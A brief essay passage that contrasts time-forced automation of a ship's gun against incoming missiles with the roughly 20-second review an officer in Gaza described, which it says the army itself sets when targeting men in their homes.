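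Sometimes speed makes individual review impossible. A missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 20 seconds after radar detects it 6 km away, so the captain has to decide beforehand whether to switch the ship's gun to automatic. The officer in Gaza also described having about 20 seconds, but when the target is a man in his home, the army usually sets the deadline through its own schedule, which commanders can change.
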